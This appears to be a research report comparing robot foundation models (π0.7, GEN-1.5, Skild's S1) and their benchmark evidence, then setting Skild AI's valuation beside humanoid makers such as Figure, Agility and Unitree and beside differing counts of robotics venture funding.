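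The main novelty in π0.7 is how it uses bad data. A model that copies clumsy recordings learns clumsy movements, so developers usually throw many recordings away. Physical Intelligence keeps them and labels each with its speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes. When the robot is at work, the prompt specifies a fast run with a quality score of five and no mistakes. The model can then learn from failed attempts, such as by seeing what a slipping shirt looks like, without imitating the failure.

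Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They sorted the recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of them and on the full set, with and without labels. As worse recordings were added, models trained with labels kept improving, while those trained without labels could get worse. If labels can replace part of the checking that Skild spends so much on, large collections of ordinary recordings become more valuable, including recordings from robots that fail often.

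Removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks considerably more than removing a random fifth. This is consistent with Skild's view that repetition adds little.

### What π0.7 can do

The best evidence for π0.7 comes from a test in which it folded shirts with a robot for which it had no laundry training data. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on pairs of small, light arms, but it tested the model on two UR5e arms, industrial machines that are longer and much heavier and sit at the sides of the table. Operators usually tilt the small robot's gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

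For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the UR5e arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms.

| | Shirts folded successfully | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ten expert operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80.0% | 85.6% |

The operators would surely improve after a few days with the new arms, and a person folding by hand would do far better than either. Still, the result supports the claim that a skill learned on one robot can carry over to another, which Skild's business also depends on. LocoFormer had shown this for walking. Ai and colleagues showed it for soft cloth, which is harder, and they measured success by whole shirts, whereas Skild averages over steps. But they tested only one new pair of arms, and all their robots had grippers with two parallel fingers.

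The model can also do some tasks for which Physical Intelligence collected no data. It can press down the plunger of a coffee press, scoop rice into a cooker or wipe a pair of headphones straight away. Longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, fail if the robot receives only the overall request, but work much better when a person talks it through steps such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". After the company trains the planning model on these instructions, the robot does the job about as well without the coach, and no one has to steer its arms at any point in the process.

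Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They say they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because their data include so many scenes that something similar may appear under another label or in the background of another job. Skild's search for pancake flips has the same problem.

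These figures cast some doubt on Skild's comparison of prompts, in which written instructions scored 9% on unseen tasks and a video scored 66%. π0.7 also takes instructions in words and does far better, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Skild's tasks last up to ten minutes, while the longest new ones for π0.7 take about five, with coaching. But coaching helped π0.7 so much that it would probably have raised Skild's 9% too. A customer could talk a robot through a new task instead of filming it, and S1's advantage over a well-built rival is likely to be much smaller than the gap between 66% and 9%.

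### Customers without revenue

Two of Physical Intelligence's partners already earn money by running its π0.6 model on their own robots, according to partner accounts published by Physical Intelligence (2026). Weave Robotics folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra packs online orders in warehouses. Ultra's robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote worker stepping in for the rest.

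Weave measures autonomy as a share of working time. If Ultra does too, its robot needed about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift. One person could in theory look after nearly 28 such robots, although several would sometimes get stuck at once. Skild has not published a comparable figure for S1. Ultra's figure covers a single shift, and the two partners wrote their accounts for Physical Intelligence's website.

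The partners also supply data. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the general model's first stage of training, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by half. This lends some support to Pathak's argument that deployed robots improve the model. But a developer doesn't need to own or install the robots to benefit, which weakens the case for Skild's more expensive approach.

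On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of an online service for other companies. The company says customers upload recordings from their own robots, train its newest models further on them and run the result on its servers. Sacra reports that early users work in farming and manufacturing. They test the trained model and use its failures to decide what to record next. Bloomberg's sources said the launch had increased investors' interest in the $20 billion round.

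Running the model on a distant server may be risky for a robot that has to react quickly. π0.7 partly reduces that risk by computing a second of movement at a time on most of the company's robots, so an arm can keep moving while it waits for the next answer. Ai and colleagues trained it to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, but a lost connection would still stop the work.

The company leaves the rest to its customers because, according to the launch announcement, construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need "an entire company". Skild has taken on much more of that work itself. Physical Intelligence would collect only a fee for the model, so it would need far more robots than Skild to reach $100 million a year in revenue, but its costs would grow more slowly.

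### Why does Generalist cost a seventh as much?

Generalist raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026, in a round led by the venture firm Radical Ventures, according to Dotson (2026) in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. The valuation includes the new money, and the company has raised more than $500 million in total, according to 吕 (2026) in *李飞飞，投出了一个独角兽*. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, and chief scientist, Andy Zeng, came from DeepMind, and Florence helped create two of Google's early robot models. The technology chief, Andrew Barry, came from the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

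Generalist trains its models on recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses and factories. People make many of these recordings with a pair of hand-held grippers. In April 2026 the company released GEN-1. It says that after training on one hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averages a 99% success rate on simple tasks where earlier models reach 64%.

GEN-1.5 followed on 19 August. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that keeps the last 30 seconds of experience in memory. A user loads this memory with a 3- to 12-second recording of someone doing a task once, and the robot then attempts the task with no change to the model's weights. Over ten tasks, such as opening a jar, pulling a zipper and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time.

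Generalist also tried very brief training. It used five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and adjusted the weights only ten times, whereas developers typically do so tens of thousands of times. Success rose to 83%, although the weights changed by less than 0.15%. Generalist concludes that the model already had most of the necessary skill and needed only a small adjustment to use it.

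Skild trained S1 specifically to follow demonstrations, but Generalist reports that its model gained this ability without such training, after more than eight months of training on ordinary recordings. The model can also combine demonstrations. Given one recording of unzipping a pouch and another of taking out money, the robot did both in a row and generated the movement in between. In another test, Generalist briefly trained the model to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a dustpan instead, the robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million training scenes and found no dustpan used that way.

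Mossalgue warns in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that Generalist's 59% and Skild's 66% come from different tests. Skild's tasks are much longer, but its 66% is an average over steps, and a person fixed the scene after each failure. Each step is therefore comparable to one of Generalist's short tasks, which makes the two results fairly close. S1 still had the harder problem, because it had to follow a long video and keep track of its place in it. It also received only a video, while Generalist's usual prompt includes recorded gripper movements.

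Investors valued Skild at seven times as much as Generalist, so $100 million would buy 5% of Generalist but only 0.7% of Skild.

Revenue explains part of the difference in valuation. Skild reported about $30 million in January, and Generalist has not announced a comparable figure. But even at a very high multiple of 100 times revenue, $30 million would account for only $3 billion of the $12 billion gap. Physical Intelligence reached an $11.5 billion valuation with no revenue.

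The size of the rounds probably affects valuations more than it should. Generalist sold a fifth of itself for $400 million, while Skild sold about a tenth for $1.4 billion. Founders rarely want to sell much more than a fifth of their company in one round, so raising a very large sum requires a high valuation. If Skild had also sold a fifth for $1.4 billion, its valuation would have been $7 billion, three and a half times Generalist's instead of seven. This doesn't explain why investors offered Skild so much money, but it means the valuations exaggerate the difference in their enthusiasm.

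Skild's lead investor also had other reasons to want it to succeed. Skild's models control legged machines, humanoids and arms, while Generalist has concentrated on two-handed work. An investor who expects one model to run every kind of robot might pay extra for that breadth. But Skild's public evidence for handling objects was weaker in January than Generalist's in June.

None of this seems enough to justify a factor of seven. Investors may have seen private results that favour Skild, but they may also have followed SoftBank. Some have also backed Skild's rivals, so they don't need to believe that Skild will win. Jeff Bezos has invested in all three companies, Nvidia in Skild and Generalist, and Sequoia in Skild and Physical Intelligence.

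Chinese developers are also valued lower than Skild. AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each raised money in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.8 billion, a fifth of Skild's (Dotson, 2026, *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding*).

### Competitors that can give their models away

Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI can pay for robot research from their own funds, so investors don't value that research separately in a funding round. They are dangerous competitors to Skild because they don't need to make money from robot models.

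Google's researchers built some of the first vision-language-action models, including RT-2 in 2023, and DeepMind published its Gemini Robotics models in 2025. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that two Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were racing DeepMind to build a model for humanoids, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. OpenAI is hiring for robotics, Dina notes. Physical Intelligence thanks OpenAI as a backer on its website, so OpenAI may compete with a company it has funded.

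Nvidia released an open model for humanoids, GR00T N1, in 2025. It can give the model away because every company that builds a robot with a free model is a possible buyer of its chips. Nvidia is also an investor in Skild, as well as its supplier and customer, even though it offers a free alternative to Skild's product. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), a paper on another robot model, cites Qwen-VLA, which belongs to a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to the title of its paper, Qwen-VLA works across tasks, environments and robot bodies, which is very close to how Skild describes the Skild Brain.

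Physical Intelligence has also given models away, publishing the weights and code of π0 in February 2025. It found that 1 to 20 hours of a user's own data were enough to adapt π0 to a variety of tasks. Multiverse Computing, which specializes in shrinking AI models, has since shrunk another of the free models, π0.5, by 60%. It now runs on a small Nvidia computer with eight gigabytes of memory. The smaller version scored 30.8% on a public benchmark called MolmoSpaces and the original scored 20.5%, according to Multiverse's own figures, reported by AIAIAI.FYI.

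A free model limits what Skild can charge, even if Skild's is better. Suppose a robot packs 500 items a day. It drops or misplaces 5% of them with a free model and 1% with Skild's, which is 20 fewer mistakes a day. If each mistake takes $2 of a worker's time to fix, Skild's model saves $40 a day, or $10,000 over a year of 250 working days. A sensible customer would pay no more than that for the better model, although the robot may save $120,000 a year in wages. Today Skild earns $111,000 to $333,000 per robot.

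The calculation changes if the free model can't do the job at all, because Skild can then charge for most of the wages saved. It also changes if mistakes are expensive, as they would be on Nvidia's assembly line, where a badly fitted part could ruin a costly computer. Skild's price is therefore safest in difficult work, and only while free models can't do it.

Bundling could be an even bigger problem for Skild than free downloads. Most factories want a working robot and someone to call when it stops, not a model they have to download and train. This protects Skild from free models offered only as downloads, but not from a robot maker that installs and supports a free model, or from a chip company that includes one with its robot computers. Skild's partners ABB and Universal Robots could do the same if a free model became good enough.

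In Skild's favour, developers tend to keep their best work to themselves. Physical Intelligence gave away π0 but offers its newest models through a paid or restricted service, and companies with long customer waiting lists have little reason to give their models away. Free models may also remain a generation behind. Skild would then have to keep paying for research to stay ahead, and customers with simple jobs would still have a free alternative.

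### What happens when outsiders run the tests?

Nearly all the results so far come from the companies that sell the models, and those companies chose the tasks, the robots and what counted as success. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, by Zhou, Ye and colleagues at several Chinese universities, describes a more neutral test, run in a simulator where any researcher can repeat it. The paper was presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

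To adapt the models to the simulated robot, they further trained those that needed it on the same 18 tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each. Then they tested each model on 23 other tasks, 75 times per task. Thirteen of these shared an object or a type of movement with the training tasks, and the other ten shared neither.

| Model | 13 related tasks | 10 unrelated tasks | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
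| π0, the best existing model | 21.7% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| VoxPoser, which plans with a language model | 18.1% | 12.1% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model | 16.9% | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues' own method | 37.6% | 20.3% | 30.1% |

Even these low averages overstate how well the models did on most tasks. π0 succeeded 97% of the time on one of the unrelated tasks, which involved a USB device, but averaged 2.5% on the other nine. Most other models also did well on the USB task. Every existing model failed completely on at least eight of the 23 tasks.

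The method that did best used an ordinary language model rather than a robot foundation model. Zhou and colleagues gave the model 18 demonstrations of other tasks, with the positions of the objects and the robot's main movements written as text, and it wrote out the movements for the new task. The simulator provided the exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to find for itself. Even so, the method's lead suggests that examples in the prompt help with new tasks, as Skild and Generalist later found with far larger models.

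They also tried the method on a real arm, which had to clear a table by stacking cups, putting them on a plate and placing a mango on top. In 20 attempts, it completed the first part eight times, the first two parts five times and the whole job once, a success rate of 5% for the whole job. If a person had corrected each failure, as Skild's testers do, and the arm had kept succeeding at the same rate on each step, its average success rate over the three steps would have been 41%. The sample is tiny, but it shows how much the two measures can differ.

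The 17.5% is an unfair measure of today's robot models because the test covers only models that anyone can download, and π0 dates from October 2024. In Ai and colleagues' own tests, π0.7 was much better than π0.5 and π0.6 at following instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. The further training on 18 simulated tasks may also have narrowed what the models could do. But the benchmark shows that the older models' general ability was much weaker than their makers' demonstrations suggested. Investors had already valued Physical Intelligence at $2.4 billion based on π0.

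No outsider seems to have run S1, π0.7 and GEN-1.5 on the same tasks with the same robot. Researchers who get access to Physical Intelligence's new service can test its latest models on their own robots, but Skild hasn't offered S1 in this way. A company confident of its lead would have much to gain from a fair test, although the test would also show rivals and customers where its model fails.

The table sets the three companies' prices beside their revenue and the best public evidence for their models.

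| Company | Latest valuation | Revenue | Best public evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | $14 billion (January 2026) | $100 million run-rate (September 2026) | Walks on ten unfamiliar simulated robots; completes 66% of the steps in unseen tasks after one video | No rate for whole tasks without help |
| Physical Intelligence | $11.5 billion (2026); in talks at about $20 billion | None (October 2026) | Folds 80% of shirts on a robot with no laundry data; one warehouse shift at 96.4% autonomy | Long new tasks need coaching first |
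| Generalist AI | $2 billion (June 2026) | No figure announced | 59% on ten short tasks after one demonstration; 99% on simple tasks after an hour of robot data | Only short, simple tasks |

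## What do investors pay for humanoid robot makers?

In September 2025, four months before Skild AI's $14 billion round, investors valued Figure AI at $39 billion. Figure is a Californian company that builds humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, and trains the model that controls them. Other private makers have recently been valued at between $1.35 billion and $8.5 billion. Two makers listed on stock exchanges in 2026. Unitree, a profitable Chinese company, was worth about $40 billion in late October. Agility Robotics, from Oregon, went public at $2.5 billion after a year with $1.8 million in revenue.

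### Selling the whole robot

Skild wants to supply the model for other companies' robots. A humanoid maker usually designs the body, trains its own model and sells the two together, so it has to pay for motors, batteries, a factory and repairs. But it also receives the full price of the robot, can choose sensors that suit its model, and can collect data from the robots it places with customers.

Agility plans to rent out its next robot, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for delivery and setup, or sell it for about $200,000, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC* (2026) reports that buyers would also pay $36,000 a year for maintenance. Over five years, renting would cost $535,000 and buying about $400,000.

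Less than half of the purchase option's total, $180,000, comes from the yearly fees, which also have to cover repairs. A company that supplied only the model could expect only part of those fees. Skild's revenue of $111,000 to $333,000 per robot per year looks even less like a software fee, because a customer could rent a complete Digit 5 for $102,000. Agility's prices are only illustrative, though, and the robot won't be generally available until late 2027.

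Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst says the rent for a robot should be comparable to the cost of human labour. The company's Digit 5 has a 20-hour battery life and can carry 50 pounds, according to *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (Deutscher, 2026). If it saved a customer $120,000 a year by replacing two shifts of workers, the customer would keep $13,000 after paying $107,000 a year, which includes the setup fee spread over five years. A robot that worked 15% more slowly than a person would lose the customer money.

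Renting out robots also uses a lot of cash, because the maker has to build each one before it receives the first month's rent. The rent and setup fee take about 21 months to add up to the $200,000 purchase price. Agility projects 7,000 Digit 5 robots at work in 2030. If each costs $100,000 to build, which is a guess, they would cost $700 million, more than Agility raised by going public. Skild could add 7,000 robots without building any, if its customers supply the machines and don't need months of engineering.

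### What private investors have paid

| Company | Date | New money | Valuation | Part of the company sold | Robots at work or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | September 2025 | More than $1 billion | $39 billion | About 3% | Trial at a BMW factory |
| Apptronik | February 2026 | $520 million | More than $5.5 billion | About 9% | Trials with customers |
| Humanoid | July 2026 | $152 million | $1.35 billion | 11% | Order for 1,000 to 2,000 by 2032 |
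| Agile Robots | November 2026 | $500 million | $8.5 billion | About 6% | About 2,000 planned for 2026 |

(The fifth column assumes that every valuation includes the new money, as Figure's and Humanoid's do.)

Figure's $39 billion valuation is the least well supported of these. Its investors bought only about 3% of the company, compared with roughly 10% in Skild's January round, and a few enthusiasts are enough to fill a round that small. Figure had also shown little commercial work. In November 2025 it reported that its robots had run for about 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where they loaded metal parts for welding. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, yet Agility went public at a sixteenth of Figure's valuation.

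A year later, Figure's price had apparently stopped rising. In October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026), which also gives the terms of the 2025 round. Blake (2026), in *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B*, puts the valuation in these talks at $38 billion before the new investment. That is slightly less than Figure's $39 billion valuation after the last round, so existing shares would have gained nothing in 13 months. Over roughly the same period, the price of a Skild share nearly tripled. The talks may still end in a different price or no deal.

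Figure needs the money because it has promised to spend $3.5 billion on computing from Nscale, a cloud company that Nvidia backs. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*, notes that Figure had raised only $1.9 billion in total. Even if it had spent none of that, it would need another $1.6 billion. Some of Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Figure would go to Nscale, which needs Nvidia's chips. That investment would cover more than a quarter of Figure's commitment, so circular financing is a more serious concern at Figure than at Skild.

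The valuation of Apptronik, a Texas company, rose in a more ordinary way. Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the February round extended a $415 million round from a year earlier and roughly tripled the valuation. Excluding the new money, the valuation was about 2.7 times the earlier one, close to each of Skild's last two increases. Existing shareholders Google, Mercedes-Benz and the investment firm B Capital led the round, and new investors included John Deere and the Qatar Investment Authority.

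Humanoid, founded in London in 2024, has a much lower valuation and a large order to support it. In May 2026 the German parts maker Schaeffler signed a binding agreement for 1,000 to 2,000 of its wheeled robots by 2032, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). Schaeffler then invested in the July round, as did Bosch, which will manufacture the robots. As both an investor and the main customer, Schaeffler knows the product well, but its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company with no stake. At the purchase price of Agility's robot, the order would be worth $200 million to $400 million over six years.

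The newest round raised $500 million for Agile Robots, a Munich company that also makes robot arms, and valued it at $8.5 billion. SoftBank led the round and Nvidia joined, according to *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deal came eight days after SoftBank learned that China had prohibited part of its purchase of ABB's robotics business. SoftBank now has large stakes in both a company that sells models for any robot and one that builds its own robots, so it can profit whichever approach succeeds.

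Another German maker, Neura Robotics, raised $1.4 billion in 2026, as much as Skild did in January. 1X, which is aiming at private homes, began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid called Neo in October 2025. A month earlier, The Information had reported that 1X was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Neo costs a tenth as much as Digit 5, so 1X would have to sell far more robots to earn the same revenue.

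Private Chinese makers are also valued below Figure. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* lists Galbot, X Square Robot, AI² Robotics and Galaxea AI at more than 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) each. AgiBot's valuation passed 10 billion yuan in 2025.

### Agility shows its accounts

Agility went public by merging with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a shell company that sells shares on a stock exchange, keeps the money in a trust account and looks for a private business to merge with. The SPAC's shareholders can vote for the merger and still ask for their money back, usually about $10 a share.

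When Agility announced the deal in June 2026, it expected to raise about $620 million, including $420 million from the trust. It published its accounts in September, and by the vote on 2 November only $164 million was left in the trust because holders of about 61% of the money had chosen cash. Foxconn, existing shareholders and new institutions put in another $201 million at $10 a share, and Agility had raised $100 million separately since June. The total was $465 million, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026).

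Many SPAC investors are funds that always take their money back before a merger, so the withdrawals may not be a harsh verdict on the accounts. In recent years, more than 90% of investors have often withdrawn. Agility therefore kept more of its trust than many such companies, and those who withdrew missed an early gain when the shares opened at $11.26 on 5 November.

But by 24 November the shares had fallen sharply, according to *Agility Robotics* (2026), an article on the German site Finanzen.net. The bank TD Cowen still saw about 160% upside, so its price target was about 2.6 times the market price. Technology shares were generally volatile that month, so some of the fall may have had little to do with robots.

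In 2025 Agility lost about $140 million from operations on revenue of $1.8 million. Le Fil Robotique puts its operating expenses at $111 million, up from $71 million in 2024. That leaves about $31 million in other costs, presumably for building the robots and running them at customers' sites. If so, Agility spent about $17 on serving customers for every dollar they paid, excluding research and administration. These costs come mostly from early deployments at nine sites that needed close support, and they should fall with experience, but they suggest that Skild's unpublished margins might also be poor.

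Investors are paying for Agility's Digit 5 robot. Agility has more than $300 million in orders for it, which depend on the robot meeting agreed specifications. At $535,000 per robot over five years, those orders would cover about 560 robots. Agility plans to have 800 robots working in 2027, although only selected customers will get them in the first half of that year. It also projects 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035.

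If Agility meets its 2030 target of 7,000 robots and rents out every one, its revenue will be about $714 million a year. At 2.4 times revenue, the multiple SoftBank agreed to pay for ABB's robotics business, Agility would be worth $1.7 billion in 2030, less than its price at the merger. For its investors to make money, the company must far exceed 7,000 robots, or the market must still value it as a fast-growing company in 2030. Skild's investors need the same things on a larger scale, but they have no public accounts or delivery targets to judge by.

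### Unitree makes a profit, and its shares swing anyway

Unitree sells humanoid and four-legged robots, and says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Its customers include many laboratories and developers.

Unitree's revenue rose 70% to 665 million yuan, or about $100 million, in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *Unitree’s first post-IPO report shows quarterly revenue growth of nearly 70%* (2026). At its September rate, Skild would take a year to earn that much. Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $273 million, according to Chen's *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026* (2026).

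Unitree's underlying profit is shrinking, though. Net profit rose 270% in the first nine months of 2026, but one-off costs had lowered the previous year's figure. Without such items, profit fell 19%, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Figures on the financial site JRJ show that underlying profit fell from 35% of revenue in 2025 to 19% in the first nine months of 2026. The main reason is higher research spending. It grew 250% in the third quarter to support work on AI for Unitree's robots, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Unitree already earns well from hardware but has apparently decided that it also needs a good model.

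Unitree listed in Shanghai on 19 August at 150.80 yuan a share. The table shows its share price since then and the company's value as a multiple of its annualized third-quarter revenue, which is about $400 million. The last column applies the same multiple to Skild's run-rate of $100 million.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of Unitree | Revenue multiple | Skild at that multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
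| Issue price, August | 150.80 yuan | $9 billion | 23 | $2.3 billion |
| Peak, 19 August | 1,100 yuan | $67 billion | 167 | $16.7 billion |
| Low, 15 October | 404 yuan | $25 billion | 61 | $6.1 billion |
| 29 October | 662 yuan | $40 billion | 101 | $10.1 billion |
| High on 10 November | 809 yuan | $49 billion | 123 | $12.3 billion |

The peak comes from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics Shares Fall 10%* (2026), the low from Zhang's *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan* (2026), and the November price from Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026).

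Skild's multiple of 140 is higher than Unitree's in October and November, but not vastly higher, and Skild's revenue is growing faster. Investors outside the small circle of venture firms are evidently willing to pay similar multiples for robotics companies, which provides some support for Skild's valuation.

But Unitree's share price in Shanghai isn't a reliable measure of value either. It fell 63% in two months and then doubled in under four weeks, when the only major news about the business was a fall in profit. Unitree sold only about a tenth of its shares in the listing, and it is hard to bet against a share in China, so small investors competing for a limited supply can push the price up a long way. Using Unitree's share price to value Skild would have given $6 billion in mid-October, less than half of Skild's $14 billion valuation.

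More listings should help show what investors will pay for robot makers. Yicai reports that Deep Robotics, Dobot and Leju have also begun the process of listing in mainland China, and that in July 16 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong. Liu Yinghang, a partner at the advisory firm Scale Partners, told Yicai that robots would have only short-term commercial value if they remained limited to demonstrations, marketing and research. This concern applies particularly to Unitree, because developers buy its robots partly in the hope that someone will build a model that makes them useful. If that takes much longer than expected, both Unitree and Skild could lose sales.

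### Does software explain the difference?

The next table compares prices with revenue and robot counts for companies where at least one of the two is known. The robot counts are not directly comparable because some are deliveries and others are only orders or plans.

| Company | Value | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple | Robots | Value per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB's robotics business | $5.4 billion | $2.28 billion (2024) | 2.4 | – | – |
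| Unitree | $40 billion (29 October 2026) | $400 million (third quarter, scaled up) | 101 | 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 | $7 million |
| Skild AI | $14 billion (January 2026) | $100 million (run-rate, September 2026) | 140 | 300 to 900 in use | $16 million to $47 million |
| Agility Robotics | $2.5 billion (merger price) | $1.8 million (2025) | 1,389 | About 560 on order | $4 million |
| Agile Robots | $8.5 billion (November 2026) | – | – | 2,000 planned for 2026 | $4 million |
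| Humanoid | $1.35 billion (July 2026) | – | – | 1,000 to 2,000 ordered | $0.7 million to $1.4 million |

These differences may arise because software is cheaper to scale than hardware, which would lead investors to pay more for model developers. Some valuations fit this explanation. Skild, at $14 billion, and Physical Intelligence, at $11.5 billion, are valued higher than Apptronik, Agile Robots, Humanoid and Agility, and Skild has the highest value per robot.

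Figure is an exception, since it builds hardware and is valued at 2.8 times as much as Skild. Its supporters could argue that Figure is mainly a model developer that also has a factory, because it trains its own model and has promised to spend more on computing than it has raised. Its valuation would then show that investors value models highly and don't mind if the developer also has to build robots. But this weakens the case for Skild's approach, because if software alone were clearly the better business, investors should want Figure to drop the factory and should value the company less until it did.

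ABB's robotics business and Unitree are a better test, because both mainly sell hardware. Buyers paid 2.4 times revenue for the ABB business and more than 100 times revenue for Unitree. Some of the gap is due to growth, since the ABB business's sales were falling and Unitree's are growing by 70% a year. Most of the rest probably comes from the hope that humanoids will become useful for general work. That hope seems to affect a robotics company's price much more than whether it sells software or hardware.

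The other explanation is that investors expect one company to dominate each category and give most of their money to the likely winner. Figure accounts for 69% of the combined value of the five Western humanoid makers with a known valuation (Figure, Agile Robots, Apptronik, Agility and Humanoid), but it has not received most of the money. The latest completed funding rounds of these five companies and Neura total about $4 billion, of which Figure raised roughly a quarter. Its lead in valuation comes mainly from investors paying a high price for a small number of shares. Skild has raised more in total than Figure ($2.2 billion against $1.9 billion).

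It is also unclear why Figure should count as the leader. Unitree has shipped more robots and makes a profit, and Agility's robots have worked far more hours for customers. Investors haven't settled on a single winner among model developers either, since Physical Intelligence may soon be valued above Skild. The theory explains why a company that seems to be ahead can raise money easily, but not how investors chose that company in the first place.

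Two of the best-known humanoid makers have no separate market price because a parent company funds them. Tesla develops its Optimus robot inside its car business, so Tesla's share price reflects investors' hopes for it. Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid. Both makers can lose money for years without having to raise money from new investors. When Hyundai bought control of Boston Dynamics from SoftBank in 2021, the deal valued the company at $1.1 billion after almost 30 years of research, a figure that the company Humanoid passed two years after it was founded.

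## How large is the funding boom, and how is it counted?

Estimates of what venture investors put into robotics in 2025 range from roughly $14 billion to $35 billion, mainly because the people compiling them count different companies. Some include military drones, self-driving cars, surgical machines and components, while others leave out one or more of these.

| Who counted | Total for 2025 | What the total covers |
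|---|---|---|
| Andra Keay, newsletter author | About $35 billion | Robotics in a broad sense, including self-driving companies and delivery drones |
| PitchBook | $27.6 billion | Includes military drones, surgical robots, components and software, but has no segment for self-driving cars |
| F-Prime, a venture firm | $21 billion (a projection) | Robotics including defence, and apparently some acquisitions |
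| Crunchbase, a database of startups | About $14 billion | Robotics without defence companies |

PitchBook's total is the easiest to take apart. Javaheri (2026), in *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, divides it into eight segments.

| Segment | Money | Deals | Largest known category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and security | $8.0 billion | 234 | Drones, $6.2 billion |
| Industrial | $5.9 billion | 201 | Assembly and manufacturing robots, $4.2 billion |
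| Consumer | $5.3 billion | 94 | – |
| Software and AI | $3.4 billion | 124 | "AI autonomy platforms", $2.5 billion |
| Medical | $1.9 billion | 83 | Surgical robots, $1.1 billion |
| Components | $1.5 billion | 134 | Sensors and cameras |
| Logistics | $1.2 billion | 81 | – |
| Farming and food (the remainder) | About $0.4 billion | 58 | – |

Drones alone raised two and a half times as much as the category that includes companies like Skild AI. Crunchbase leaves defence companies out of its robotics count, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les levées de fonds dans la robotique s’envolent, les usines européennes ralentissent* (2026). Without defence, PitchBook's total falls to $19.6 billion, which accounts for almost 60% of the gap between the PitchBook and Crunchbase totals. The rest may come from components, surgical robots, or deals that only one of the databases found.

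*Robotics Funding Rounds by Month* (Keay, 2026) adds up the rounds announced each month. Its June 2026 list includes the self-driving companies Nuro and Applied Intuition. About a third of that month's entries had no amount, so even this high total probably misses some money, although the missing amounts are likely to be small.

F-Prime's projection has a different problem because it counts acquisitions, which pay a company's previous owners rather than the company itself. It attributes 63% of all robotics investment to defence, or about $13 billion, which is $5 billion more than PitchBook found. Robotics & Automation News' *F-Prime’s ‘State of Robotics 2025’ report shows record $21 billion investment* links the high share to deals such as the $4.1 billion acquisition of BlueHalo, a defence company.

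### Two companies, 44% of the money

The totals for 2026 are much larger and differ even more.

| Count | Period | Total | Skild's $1.4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase, physical AI | First half | $47.4 billion | 3% |
| The same without Waymo and Anduril | First half | $26.4 billion | 5% |
| Mergermarket, physical AI in North America, including acquisitions | First quarter | $24.2 billion | 6% |
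| Crunchbase, robotics | To June | $18.8 billion | 7% |
| ITJuzi, embodied AI in China | First half | 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) | – |
| Dealroom, humanoids | To 22 July | $8.7 billion | – |

(These counts overlap, so they can't be added together. "Embodied AI" is the usual Chinese term for AI that controls robots.)

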